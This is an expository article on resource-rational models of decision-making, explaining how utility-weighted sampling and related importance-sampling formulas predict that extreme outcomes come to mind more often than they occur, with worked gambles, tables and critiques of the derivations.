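# Choosing which outcomes to sample: resource-rational models of decision-making under limited computation

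## The problem of estimating expected utility from a few imagined outcomes

Resource-rational models of decision-making are mathematical accounts, from cognitive science, of how someone with little time and limited computing power can best choose between actions whose results are uncertain. Most actions could turn out in more ways than anyone can think through, so a person imagines or recalls a handful of possible outcomes and judges the action by those. In two models, utility-weighted sampling and sample-based expected utility, very good and very bad outcomes should come to mind more often than they happen, although it seems natural to think of outcomes in proportion to their chances. Psychologists have used these models to explain why an improbable prize or disaster sometimes sways people far too much and sometimes hardly at all.

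### Expected utility and sampling

The yardstick for a good choice is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is from the decision-maker's point of view, and the expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

Here a is the action, o is one of its possible outcomes, p is the probability of that outcome and u is its utility. If each point is worth one unit of utility, a gamble that gives 40 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 0 = 4. Expected utility theory prescribes the action with the highest expected utility.

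The expected utility of a laboratory gamble is a sum that takes seconds to compute. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) note that many real decisions have infinitely many possible outcomes, so the sum becomes an integral that is in general intractable. People can simplify the problem by grouping outcomes ("the stock goes up", "the stock goes down"), but Lieder and colleagues treat grouping as one of the shortcuts people use rather than as part of the problem itself.

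Statisticians often approximate such integrals by drawing values at random and averaging them, and the same trick is open to a mind that can simulate the future. A sample, in this sense, is one outcome that the decision-maker imagines or recalls, and s is the number of samples drawn before deciding. The probabilities with which outcomes come to mind make up the sampling distribution, q, which may differ from the true probabilities p. When q equals p, the procedure is representative sampling, and the estimate is a plain average:

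Û = [u(o₁) + u(o₂) + … + u(oₛ)] / s, with each outcome drawn from p

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true expected utility over many repetitions. If utilities measure the gain or loss from acting rather than not acting, the decision-maker acts when the estimate is above zero.

Lieder and colleagues assume that the mind can simulate only one outcome at a time, so the time a decision takes grows in proportion to the number of outcomes imagined.

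### The steps of a resource-rational analysis

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) sets out the general method in five steps. First, the researcher describes a mental ability as a problem with an ideal solution. Here the problem is to find the action with the highest expected utility. Second, the researcher makes assumptions about the mind's architecture, including which class of algorithms it could run, how much time and mental resources they use, and how much a more accurate answer is worth. In the models discussed here, the algorithms draw samples and average them. Third, the researcher searches that class for the algorithm that maximises the expected utility of the result minus the expected disutility of the time and mental resources used to get it. The fourth step is to compare the algorithm's predictions with what people do. Finally, the researcher revises the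 description of the task or the assumed architecture where the predictions are wrong, and either repeats the process or stops.

The method extends rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson introduced in 1990. In Anderson's version, the modeller also derives behaviour from a goal and an environment, but assumes as little as possible about computational limits. It therefore cannot explain errors that arise because thinking is slow. Resource-rational analysts treat that slowness as part of the problem people have to solve.

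Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, development and learning have already done most of the optimisation and left people with rules of thumb. People therefore never have to solve a harder optimisation problem to save effort on an easier one. Lieder and Griffiths also allow researchers to stop at the fifth step even if behaviour still departs substantially from the predictions, as long as they have made a reasonable attempt to model the constraints from the available evidence. Researchers can therefore respond to a mismatch by revising the architecture or by concluding that people fall short of the optimum, and the choice depends on how much independent evidence there is about the constraints.

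### How many samples are worth their time

For a decision-maker who samples, the derivation involves choosing how many outcomes to imagine and which ones. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) studied how many to imagine and assumed that sampling was representative.

Vul and colleagues had noticed that people's judgments often vary as if each person had drawn very few samples. In one experiment they discuss, participants guessed the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the best possible prediction, but the spread of individual guesses resembled the spread of real baking times, as though each participant had recalled one or a few cakes and answered accordingly. (They acknowledge that the spread might also arise because each participant has only ever known a few cakes.) Critics argued that behaviour based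 on only a few samples does not fit the view of human thinking as Bayesian inference, in which a person weighs all the possibilities by their probability given the evidence. Vul and colleagues asked whether a few samples might be the right number.

The simplest case is a choice between two options, one of which is correct. The agent imagines k states of the world, drawn according to the probabilities it assigns them, and picks the option that is correct in most of them. Suppose the probability that a given option is correct is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. An agent who knows this probability exactly is then right 75% of the time, and one who guesses at random is right 50% of the time. A single sample raises accuracy to about 67%, and three samples raise it only to 70%.

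Sampling is worthwhile only if the remaining gain in accuracy outweighs the time it takes. Suppose that someone has 100 seconds, that acting on a decision takes one second, and that each correct choice earns a dollar while mistakes lose nothing. Guessing, which is right half the time, yields 100 decisions and about $50. Taking one sample per decision, at a second each, leaves time for only 50 decisions, so even perfect accuracy could not earn more than $50, and the best policy is to guess without sampling.

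When a mistake loses as many points as a correct choice gains, guessing gains nothing on average, so some thought is worthwhile. The best number of samples then depends on the ratio of the time an action takes to the time a sample takes. Vul and colleagues found that a single sample is best for ratios below 10. For example, if acting takes two seconds and imagining an outcome takes 0.4 seconds, the ratio is 5. An agent who draws one sample per decision makes 25 decisions in a minute and nets about 8.3 points. An agent who draws three makes better decisions, but makes fewer than 19 of them and nets 7.5 points. Vul and colleagues consider ratios near 10 reasonable for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few hundred milliseconds, but they call this speculation.

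Vul and colleagues also looked for signs that people think longer when more is at stake. Across 25 earlier studies in which participants repeatedly predicted which of two options would pay off, the estimated number of samples rose with the money to be gained by choosing well (a correlation of 0.61). But they inferred the number of samples from participants' choices by assuming that people sample. The correlation is therefore better evidence that people take more care over larger sums than that they do it by sampling.

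A "sample" here is an imagined outcome. Psychologists also use the word for an observation of the world, as when a participant presses a button to see what it pays. Vul and colleagues distinguish the two but expect a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy in both.

The two-option analysis also makes an assumption that matters more for what follows: all correct answers are equally good, and all mistakes are equally bad. A rare mistake therefore matters little, since it can never be worse than a common one. Vul and colleagues recognized this weakness and gave Russian roulette as an example of a game in which an agent that takes few samples could miss the most important outcome. They suggested that such an agent might sample high-stakes possibilities more often than their probability warrants.

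### Where representative sampling fails

Lieder and colleagues assign utilities to the outcomes of Russian roulette, played with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. The player survives with probability 5/6 and gains 1 unit of utility compared with declining, from the thrill and from avoiding ridicule. The player dies with probability 1/6, which has a utility of −1,000,000,000. The expected utility of playing is about −167 million, so declining is clearly the better choice.

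If the player decides by representative sampling, one imagined death among the samples pulls the average far below zero, so the player accepts only if every sample is a survival. The probability of accepting after s samples is therefore (5/6)ˢ, which is 83% for one sample, 40% for five and 16% for ten. The player needs 51 samples to decline at least 99.99% of the time.

Lieder and colleagues call this much sampling potentially very time-consuming. Yet at 0.3 seconds a sample it takes about 15 seconds, which is not long for a life-or-death decision, and a player who thinks longer when the stakes are high might well take that long. Russian roulette shows that relying on one or two samples is reckless here, but it doesn't rule out representative sampling.

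Their other example does. Someone considers riding a motorcycle without a helmet, with a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth −1,000,000,000, while every other outcome has a utility between −1 and 1. The expected utility is about −1,000, so the ride is a bad idea. The probability that n representative samples all miss the disaster is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, and this falls to one half only when n reaches about 693,000. Almost 700,000 imagined rides, in other words, give no more than an even chance of considering the disaster at all. At 0.3 seconds each they would take 58 hours. (Readers who look up the first version of the example, in Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2014), *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making*, will find 700 million, a slip that the later article corrects.)

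The estimate is unbiased, but it varies so much that it usually leads to the wrong decision. Suppose that 100,000 people each imagine ten rides. About 99,999 of them never think of the disaster and arrive at an estimate between −1 and 1. The one who does think of it arrives at roughly −100 million. The estimates average about −1,000, which is the correct expected utility, but no individual's estimate is close to that, and nearly everyone decides to ride.

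A blanket rule would not help the rider either. Ignoring every one-in-a-million chance is harmless if the worst case is a loss of 1,000, which contributes only −0.001 to the expected utility, but disastrous if the loss is a billion. Refusing every action that could conceivably end in catastrophe would rule out driving and air travel. The decision-maker has to consider the disaster and weight it roughly by its probability.

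Lieder and colleagues infer from the "robustness of human decision-making" that the brain must use a better sampling method than this one. This argument about people is weak, since some people do ride without helmets. The example shows only that, with few samples and rare catastrophes, a mind that imagined outcomes at their true frequencies would do badly, and one that imagined the catastrophe more often could do better. To specify how much more often, Lieder and colleagues propose utility-weighted sampling, in which an outcome comes to mind in proportion to its probability times its extremity.

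### Rare and extreme outcomes, sampling and weighting

The motorcycle disaster is both rare and extreme, and people tend not to distinguish the two in ordinary speech. A rare outcome has a low probability, whereas an extreme outcome has a utility far from some reference value, such as the action's expected utility. For example, a gamble with a 45% chance of winning 100 points, a 45% chance of losing 100 and a 10% chance of nothing has an expected utility of zero. The win and the loss are both extreme, though neither is rare. The only rare outcome is getting nothing, which is not extreme because its utility equals the expected utility.

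Whether an outcome counts as extreme depends on the reference value, and researchers do not all use the same one. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, call an outcome extreme if it is the best or worst among all the options a person faces. One of their gambles paid 40 points with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1, in a session where other gambles could lose 40. They classed zero as rare but not extreme because it lay midway between −40 and 40. But zero is 36 points from the gamble's own expected value of 36, while 40 is only 4 points from it, so zero is the more extreme outcome by that measure. A model that favours extreme outcomes will therefore favour different ones depending on the reference value its designer picks.

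The distinction also matters for behaviour. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) used risky options with two equally likely outcomes. People's choices still differed sharply depending on whether they had read the odds or learned them by playing. Rarity cannot explain that difference, and Ludvig and Spetch suggest that experience may give extreme outcomes too much weight.

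"Too much weight" can refer to an outcome's sampling frequency, which is how often the decision-maker imagines it, or to its decision weight, which is how much it counts in the final estimate or choice. In either case, the outcome is overweighted if the quantity exceeds its true probability and underweighted if the quantity falls short. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) introduced decision weights to the study of risky choice in *Prospect theory*, replacing probabilities with weights that are generally lower, except when the probabilities are small. They studied decisions from description, in which the odds are stated. Mason and colleagues report that in decisions from experience, in which people learn the odds from past outcomes, people consistently choose as if rare outcomes were underweighted.

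People can overestimate how often a rare outcome occurs and still choose as if it were rarer than it is. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, had 24 students choose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a risky button that lost them 20 points with probability 0.15 and nothing otherwise. Both options lose 3 points on average. In the second half of the task, the students estimated the chance of the large loss at 27% but chose the risky button 80% of the time, as if the chance were below 15%. Fifteen of the 24 both overestimated the chance and favored the risky button. A preference for risk when facing losses might explain these choices, but the pattern also held in a second study that pooled a condition with losses and one with gains. The result does not measure the sampling distribution, because judged frequency is only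 an indirect sign of how often an outcome comes to mind, but it does show that decision weights cannot be inferred directly from people's frequency estimates.

In a sampling model, we can calculate the exact gap between how often an outcome comes to mind and its average weight in the decision. Suppose a gamble pays 40 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, but the win comes to mind half the time. The decision-maker can correct for this by giving each sample an importance weight, p/q, which is the outcome's true probability divided by its sampling probability, and dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights. The importance weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the win and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the zero. Over very many samples, the win's decision weight approaches its true probability of 0.1. With two samples, it averages 0.3. With one sample, the importance weight cancels in the division,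 so the decision weight averages 0.5, the same as the win's sampling probability.

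## Deriving the best sampling distribution when samples are many

Someone who imagines certain outcomes more often than they occur can correct for this with importance weights. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and decades ago they worked out which sampling distribution makes it most accurate. Utility-weighted sampling adapts their result.

### Two ways of using the weights

The ordinary form of importance sampling multiplies each sampled utility by its importance weight, w = p/q, and averages the results:

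Û = [w(o₁)·u(o₁) + … + w(oₛ)·u(oₛ)] / s, with each outcome drawn from q

The weights cancel the over- and undersampling on average, so the estimate is unbiased. In any one set of samples, however, the weights rarely average exactly 1. For example, if every outcome of an action has a utility of 5 and the weights average 0.8, the ordinary estimate is 4 instead of 5.

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, discusses this defect and its simplest repair, which is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples. The result is the self-normalised estimate:

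Û = [w(o₁)·u(o₁) + … + w(oₛ)·u(oₛ)] / [w(o₁) + … + w(oₛ)]

The constant action now gets its correct value of 5. More generally, as Llorente and Martino (2025) note in *Optimality in importance sampling*, the estimate always lies between the lowest and highest utilities in the sample. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the estimate, so the decision-maker needs to know only the weights' relative sizes. However, the estimate is somewhat biased, because the sum in the denominator varies from one set of samples to the next. Lieder and colleagues hypothesise that the brain uses a strategy similar to the self-normalised version.

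### Why variance matters more than bias

Lieder and colleagues judge a sampling distribution by the mean squared error of its estimate, which equals squared bias plus variance. They use this measure because the utility someone loses by choosing the wrong action can be no larger than the error in the estimate behind that choice. A small error therefore keeps the loss small, but the error sets only an upper limit on the loss, so the most accurate estimate need not produce the best choices.

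Both parts of the error follow from one rearrangement. Writing EU for the true expected utility and subtracting it from the self-normalised estimate gives

Û − EU = [average of w·(u − EU)] / [average of w]

where both averages run over the s samples. The weights have a mean of 1 under q, so the denominator settles close to 1 as samples accumulate, and the error is then nearly equal to the numerator. The numerator is an average of s independent terms, each with a mean of zero. Its variance is therefore the variance of a single term divided by s:

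Variance ≈ (1/s) · Σ [p(o)² / q(o)] · (u(o) − EU)²

The bias arises because the denominator still fluctuates a little, and the same weights appear in the numerator, so the two fluctuate together. Replacing 1/(1 + δ) with 1 − δ, where δ is the small gap between the denominator and 1, gives

Bias ≈ (1/s) · Σ [p(o)² / q(o)] · (EU − u(o))

The bias and variance both shrink in proportion to 1/s, but the mean squared error includes the square of the bias, which shrinks as 1/s². Going from 10 samples to 100 therefore cuts the variance by a factor of 10 and the squared bias by a factor of 100. With many samples, almost all the remaining error is variance, so the sampling distribution that gives the estimate the least variance also gives it very nearly the least error.

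### The distribution with the least variance

The sampling distribution q affects the variance only through the sum Σ (p²/q)·(u − EU)². Raising q for one outcome shrinks that outcome's term but leaves less for the others, because the values of q must add up to 1. The best q minimizes this sum under that constraint, and it can be derived in three steps.

1. Define r(o) = p(o)·|u(o) − EU| / q(o). The sum to be minimised is the average of r² over outcomes drawn from q.
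2. The average of a squared quantity is never smaller than the square of its average, because the difference between them is a variance. When r is averaged over q, the q cancels and leaves Σ p(o)·|u(o) − EU|. Call this number D. It is the average distance between an outcome's utility and the expected utility, and it does not depend on q. The sum can therefore never be smaller than D².
3. The sum equals D² only if r has the same value for every outcome, which requires

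q(o) = p(o)·|u(o) − EU| / D

LLorente and Martino prove by this route that the distribution is optimal, and Lieder and colleagues reach the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard method for minimising a quantity under a constraint. Sampling from this distribution instead of using representative sampling reduces the approximate variance from Σ p·(u − EU)²/s to D²/s.

Dividing the formula by p gives q/p = |u − EU|/D. The decision-maker therefore oversamples an outcome when its distance from the expected utility is greater than the average distance, D, and undersamples it when the distance is smaller. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, sampling extreme outcomes more often means sampling moderate ones less often. The ratio doesn't depend on how rare an outcome is, so a common outcome and a rare one at the same distance from the expected utility are oversampled by the same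 factor.

The formula also implies that half of the samples come from outcomes above the expected utility and half from outcomes below it, because the probability-weighted deviations on each side have the same total size. In a gamble with only two outcomes, each sample is therefore equally likely to be either one, whatever their true probabilities. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, sets a special case as an exercise, where the best self-normalised sampler for estimating the probability of a rare event produces that event half the time.

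How much this helps depends on the gamble. If the two outcomes are equally likely, representative sampling is already optimal. The motorcyclist's disaster, by contrast, has a one-in-a-million chance. If we treat all the other outcomes as worth zero, the disaster should make up half of the motorcyclist's samples, which reduces the approximate variance by a factor of about 250,000.

However, the variance stays above zero whenever the outcomes differ in utility, because D is then positive. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, stresses that this limit would hold even for someone who could sample from the ideal distribution.

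### A gamble with three outcomes

Consider an action with a 1% chance of losing 100, a 59% chance of changing nothing and a 40% chance of gaining 5. Its expected utility is 0.01 × (−100) + 0.59 × 0 + 0.40 × 5 = 1. Each outcome's weight is its probability times its utility's distance from 1. The weights add up to D = 3.20, and dividing each weight by D gives the sampling distribution.

| Outcome | p | Distance from 1 | p × distance | q | Weight p/q |
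|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.01 | 101 | 1.01 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 3.20 |
| +5 | 0.40 | 4 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The loss is about 32 times as likely to come to mind as it is to happen. The gain is 4 from the mean, slightly more than the average distance of 3.20, so the decision-maker oversamples it too, by a quarter. The most probable outcome is less than a third as likely to come to mind as it is to happen.

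Under representative sampling the variance is 109/s, and the rare loss contributes 102 of the 109. Under the optimal distribution the approximate variance is 3.20²/s, or 10.24/s, so someone who imagined outcomes at their true frequencies would need more than ten times as many samples to be equally accurate. Ignoring the bias looks safe, because according to the approximation it is 0.64/s, so with ten samples the squared bias is about 0.004, against a variance of about 1.

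The formula for the bias is inaccurate with very few samples. After one sample, the estimate is the utility of the sampled outcome, which averages about −29, so the true bias is about −30, while the formula gives 0.64. Owen warns that even with larger samples, the variance formula gives the variance of an approximation to the estimate, which need not be close to the variance of the estimate itself.

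### How the weights undo the oversampling

As in the earlier gamble with a 40-point prize, the weights restore the true probabilities in the long run. For the loss, a 32% share of the samples times a weight of about 0.03 gives its true probability of 0.01. The loss comes to mind 32% of the time however long the decision-maker thinks, but its average decision weight falls from 0.32 with one sample to 0.11 with two, 0.013 with ten and 0.0102 with a hundred.

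Lieder and colleagues apply the same reasoning to judgments of frequency. If people estimate an event's frequency from weighted samples, the approximate bias implies that they overestimate the frequency of extreme events by a larger factor than that of moderate ones, and that the relative error shrinks as 1/s.

The model can explain why people overweight extreme outcomes only if they draw few samples, because a person who drew many and weighted them properly would hardly overweight extreme outcomes at all when choosing. Yet the derivation of this sampling distribution leaves out bias on the ground that samples are many. Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths give the motivation in their slides, *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, as "In small samples variance kills you". That is a fair description of what happened to the motorcyclists who imagined ten representative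 rides, but it does not establish that the distribution that is best for many samples is also the best replacement for representative sampling when a person can draw only two or three.

### The formula needs the answer in advance

To sample from the optimal distribution, the decision-maker has to know the expected utility, which is what the samples are meant to estimate. Statisticians often solve the same problem in rounds. Llorente and Martino suggest replacing the unknown value with an estimate and improving it iteratively. Owen surveys a family of such adaptive methods, which use each batch of samples to choose a better distribution for the next. These methods suit a computer that can draw thousands of samples, but a person who has time to imagine only three outcomes can't use most of them to work out how to sample.

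Lieder and colleagues therefore replace the expected utility with a reference value that is available beforehand. One candidate is the average utility ū of the outcomes of earlier decisions in similar situations, which gives

q(o) ∝ p(o)·|u(o) − ū|

where ∝ means "is proportional to". They cite evidence that learning mechanisms in the midbrain keep track of such an average automatically. If the decision-maker has no relevant experience, they propose zero. An unfamiliar action that may turn out well or badly is as likely to be better than nothing as worse, and they call zero the most principled guess. Outcomes then come to mind in proportion to p(o)·|u(o)|.

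A second circularity remains, since the decision-maker seems to need to know each outcome's utility before thinking of it. A proposed answer is that memory could store extreme experiences more strongly, so that they come to mind more often without any calculation.

For the three-outcome gamble, we can calculate how much a wrong reference value worsens the estimate. The baseline is representative sampling, which has a variance of 109/s.

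| Reference value | q for −100, 0 and +5 | Approximate variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the expected utility) | 0.32, 0.18, 0.50 | 10.24/s |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 | 11.7/s |
| 10 | 0.12, 0.66, 0.22 | 20.4/s |
| 0.01 | 0.33, 0.002, 0.66 | 184/s |
| 0 | 0.33, 0, 0.67 | the estimate settles on 2.44 instead of 1 |

A reference value of 10 is twice the best possible outcome, yet it gives less than a fifth of the variance of representative sampling. A value of 0.01 is much closer to the truth but does worse than representative sampling. Accuracy matters less than whether a common outcome lies very near the reference value. Such an outcome is rarely sampled, and when it is, its weight is so large (about 300 in this case) that it outweighs everything else in the sample.

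If the reference value is exactly zero, the most probable outcome never comes to mind, and no weight can correct for an outcome that is absent. Hesterberg states the general condition: the self-normalised estimate approaches the right answer only if q is positive wherever p is. Here the estimate approaches the average of the two remaining outcomes, (−1 + 2)/0.41 = 2.44, however many samples the decision-maker draws. The gamble that pays 40 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing fares worse. Only the win ever comes to mind, so the estimate is 40 every time, ten times the true value of 4. (The exact optimum also skips any outcome whose utility equals the expected utility, but this is harmless, since removing values equal to an average leaves the average unchanged.)

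Leaving out outcomes worth zero inflates the estimate without changing its sign, so after many samples the decision-maker still knows whether acting is better than doing nothing. Comparing separate estimates is riskier, because a person who valued the three-outcome gamble at 2.44 would prefer it to a certain gain of 2, although the gamble is worth only 1.

In their 2014 paper, Lieder and colleagues justified using zero as the reference when the expected utility is "not too far from zero". That condition is too weak. The three-outcome gamble has an expected utility of 1 on a scale from −100 to 5, and the substitution still fails because most of the probability is on an outcome with zero utility. The 2018 version reduces the problem by adding random noise to the utilities, so an outcome worth nothing seldom registers as exactly zero and can still be sampled.

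Hesterberg's remedy for poorly chosen distributions is the defensive mixture, which draws a fixed fraction λ of the samples from the true probabilities. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, and the approximate variance is at most 1/λ times that of representative sampling. Hesterberg generally uses fractions between 0.1 and 0.5. If the decision-maker in the three-outcome gamble draws a tenth of the samples representatively and the rest with the zero reference, the estimate approaches the correct value of 1, with an approximate variance of 13.3/s, not much above the minimum. Utility-weighted sampling has no such component, but a mind that sometimes imagined outcomes according to their true probabilities would have one.

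### When the substitute decides better than the optimum

In Russian roulette the zero reference does better than the formula it approximates. Under the exact optimum, death comes to mind half the time, as either outcome does in any two-outcome gamble. A player would need 14 samples to decline at least 99.99% of the time, compared with 51 under representative sampling. With the zero reference, the probability that the first sample is death is

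(1/6 × 1,000,000,000) / (1/6 × 1,000,000,000 + 5/6 × 1) > 0.9999

so one sample is enough. For the ride without a helmet, Lieder and colleagues calculate that a single sample brings up the disaster at least 99.85% of the time.

After one sample, the estimate behind the roulette decision is almost always −1 billion, about six times the true expected utility of −167 million. Lieder and colleagues regard this bias as beneficial because it makes the right decision easier to reach. That is reasonable for roulette, where a player who only has to accept or decline needs to know the sign of the expected utility but not its size. But they derived the formula from a different argument, by minimising the error of the estimate over many samples. The zero reference works here because outcomes come to mind in proportion to how much they add to or subtract from the expected utility, so the outcome that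 matters most to the decision is also sampled most often.

### From Monte Carlo statistics to psychology

Utility-weighted sampling with a reference value of zero is older than the version that uses the expected utility as the reference value. Importance sampling began as a way to simulate rare events, and Hesterberg traces its use for estimating small probabilities to nuclear shielding calculations around 1950. He credits Kahn and Marshall (1953) with the optimal distribution for the ordinary estimate, which is the version with zero, or q ∝ p·|u| in the notation used here.

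In their 1964 book on Monte Carlo methods, Hammersley and Handscomb described importance sampling as replacing a quantity that varies widely with a reweighted one, then averaging that. The statistician chooses q to make the reweighted quantity as nearly constant as possible. If every utility is positive, the best q makes it exactly constant, so a single sample gives the right answer. But calculating the weights requires already knowing the expected utility.

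For the three-outcome gamble, the ordinary estimate has a variance of 8/s when q ∝ p·|u|, which is lower than the self-normalised minimum of 10.24/s. Skipping the outcome worth zero does no harm there, because it adds nothing to the sum of weighted utilities. But computing the ordinary estimate requires the average absolute utility, which is 3 here and is no easier to find than the expected utility itself. Utility-weighted sampling with the zero reference thus uses the distribution that is best for the ordinary estimate but computes the self-normalised one, which is why its estimate converges to 2.44.

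Self-normalised estimates became important in Bayesian statistics, where researchers often know the probabilities only up to a constant factor. Kloek and Van Dijk (1978) used an "importance function" to calculate Bayesian estimates in econometrics. *Bayesian Inference in Econometric Models Using Monte Carlo Integration* (Geweke, 1989) developed the approach systematically and gave conditions under which the estimates converge to the true values. According to Hesterberg, he found the best sampling distribution, which depends on distance from the mean, in 1988, and Geweke reached it by a different route in 1989.

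Lieder and colleagues connected this mathematics to how people think in 2014, when they treated the random draws as imagined outcomes and named the result utility-weighted sampling. Earlier work had already linked importance sampling to neural networks and to psychological models based on remembered examples. The 2014 version used only zero as the reference, and the 2018 article by Lieder and colleagues added the average from past experience. *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* (Nobandegani and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for the sampling distribution that depends on the number of samples and approaches p·|u − EU| as that number grows.

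## Adjusting the distribution to the number of samples

The formula for utility-weighted sampling does not contain s, the number of samples, so someone with an hour to decide should draw more samples than someone with a second, but of the same outcomes in the same proportions. *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* treats this as a gap, because people switch strategies under time pressure and the formula is best only when there are many samples. Nobandegani and colleagues propose a distribution that depends on s, and sample-based expected utility is based on it. In the published version they add that it "remains rational for both small and large values of s", and they offer it to statisticians as a new distribution for importance sampling in general.

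### What the formula does

Let d(o) = u(o) − EU be the distance, with its sign, between an outcome's utility and the expected utility. The formula is then

q(o) ∝ p(o) · √( d(o)² + |d(o)|/√s )

The formula can also be written as the many-sample optimum, p·|d|, multiplied by a correction factor of √(1 + 1/(|d|·√s)). If |d| is much larger than 1/√s, the factor is close to 1 and outcomes come to mind in proportion to p·|d|. If |d| is much smaller than 1/√s, the second term under the root is much larger than the first, and outcomes come to mind in proportion to p·√|d|. An outcome nine times as far from the mean as another is then oversampled three times as much instead of nine. The boundary between the two cases is a distance of 1 for one sample and 0.1 for a hundred, so the formula approaches p·|d| as s grows.

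For the gamble with a 1% chance of losing 100, a 59% chance of nothing and a 40% chance of gaining 5, the formula gives these sampling probabilities:

| Samples | −100 | 0 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Very many | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

When samples are few, the moderate outcome should get a slightly larger share of them, mostly taken from the loss. But even someone who can imagine only one outcome should think of the loss 28% of the time, or 28 times as often as it happens.

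The correction matters more when the decision-maker has to guess the reference value. With a guess of 0.01, the many-sample formula had an approximate variance of 184/s for this gamble. The 2018 formula with s = 10 makes the most common outcome more than five times as likely to be sampled and reduces the variance to about 39/s. Nobandegani and colleagues do not mention this advantage, which resembles that of Hesterberg's defensive mixture. The advantage is only partial, because an outcome exactly at the reference value still has no chance of being sampled.

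### The derivation

Nobandegani and colleagues start from the approximate bias and variance that Lieder and colleagues used, but keep both. Three sums make the argument easier to follow:

V = Σ (p²/q)·d², B = Σ (p²/q)·d, A = Σ (p²/q)·|d|

The variance is approximately V/s and the squared bias is approximately B²/s². A is at least |B| because the terms in A cannot cancel.

1. Add the two parts of the error to get V/s + B²/s².
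2. Replace V/s with V²/s, on the assumption that V²/s is at least as large. The paper calls this a "mild technical condition".
3. Replace B with A, and use the fact that the sum of two squares is never larger than the square of the sum. The approximate error is then at most (V/√s + A/s)².
4. Choose q to minimise V/√s + A/s, which equals Σ (p²/q)·(d²/√s + |d|/s). Each term is a constant divided by q, so the best q is proportional to the square root of that constant, and this gives the formula.

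The algebra is correct, but the resulting distribution minimises an upper bound on an approximation to the error. It doesn't necessarily minimise the approximation, let alone the error itself.

The condition in the second step is also stricter than it sounds, because the number of samples cancels out and leaves V ≥ 1. For example, a gamble might give 1 unit of utility with probability 1/6 and otherwise nothing. If each outcome comes to mind half the time, V is 0.077, so the condition fails. With ten samples, the supposed upper bound is 0.0027, which is smaller than the approximate error it should exceed, 0.0081.

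### Why the units matter

Both the condition and the formula depend on the units of utility. Utility has no natural unit in expected utility theory, because doubling every utility leaves every choice between gambles unchanged. Doubling also leaves the many-sample optimum unchanged, because p·|d| doubles for every outcome and the proportions stay the same. In the 2018 formula, however, d² quadruples while |d| only doubles, so the proportions change.

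Suppose the gamble with odds of 1 in 6 pays a dollar, and the decision-maker will draw one sample. The win should come to mind 36% of the time if a dollar is worth one unit of utility, and 49% of the time if a cent is. Multiplying every utility by c has the same effect on the formula as multiplying the number of samples by c², so a person who counts in cents should sample as if they were going to draw 10,000 samples instead of one.

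The problem comes from the derivation, which adds V, a squared utility, to A, a plain utility. This is like adding an area to a length. Taking the square root of the variance first would have avoided it. The approximate error is always at most (√V/√s + A/s)², with no condition on V, and the distribution that minimises this bound is

q(o) ∝ p(o) · √( d(o)² + 2√V·|d(o)|/√s )

Here √V is in units of utility, so the proportions no longer depend on the scale. V depends on q, so the two have to be solved for together. The 2018 formula has the number 1 in place of 2√V. A modeller can still use that formula by choosing a scale for utility, but the scale is then a hidden parameter that affects the predictions as much as s does.

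Nobandegani and colleagues call their model "unimaginably robust" because its predicted choices keep the same pattern of risk preferences even if the decision-maker overestimates the number of samples, s, by a factor of 100 million. This robustness to errors in s also suggests that the size of the correction hardly matters for these predictions, because when s is that large, the sampling distribution is almost exactly p·|d| unless an outcome is extremely close to the reference value.

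Changing the bound does not correct the variance approximation it relies on. The formula V/s omits terms of order 1/s², the same order as the squared bias that the derivation is meant to include. In the gamble with odds of 1 in 6, when each outcome comes to mind half the time, the squared bias is about 0.034/s², while all the terms of that order total about 0.309/s², nine times as much. Llorente and Martino also state the variance approximation only for a "large enough" number of samples, so an argument about two or three samples has to use the exact error.

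### Exact errors in a gamble with two outcomes

The exact error is easy to calculate for a gamble with two outcomes. Suppose the rare outcome has probability 1/6, as in Russian roulette, and utility 1, while the common outcome has utility 0. The expected utility is then 1/6. Measuring utility on a different scale multiplies all the errors for a given sampling distribution by the same number.

Suppose the rare outcome comes to mind with probability θ. Its importance weight is (1/6)/θ, and that of the common outcome is (5/6)/(1 − θ). If k of the s samples are the rare outcome, the self-normalised estimate is

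Û(k) = k·(1/6)/θ ÷ [ k·(1/6)/θ + (s − k)·(5/6)/(1 − θ) ]

The mean squared error is the average of (Û(k) − 1/6)² over all values of k, weighted by the binomial probability C(s,k)·θᵏ·(1 − θ)ˢ⁻ᵏ.

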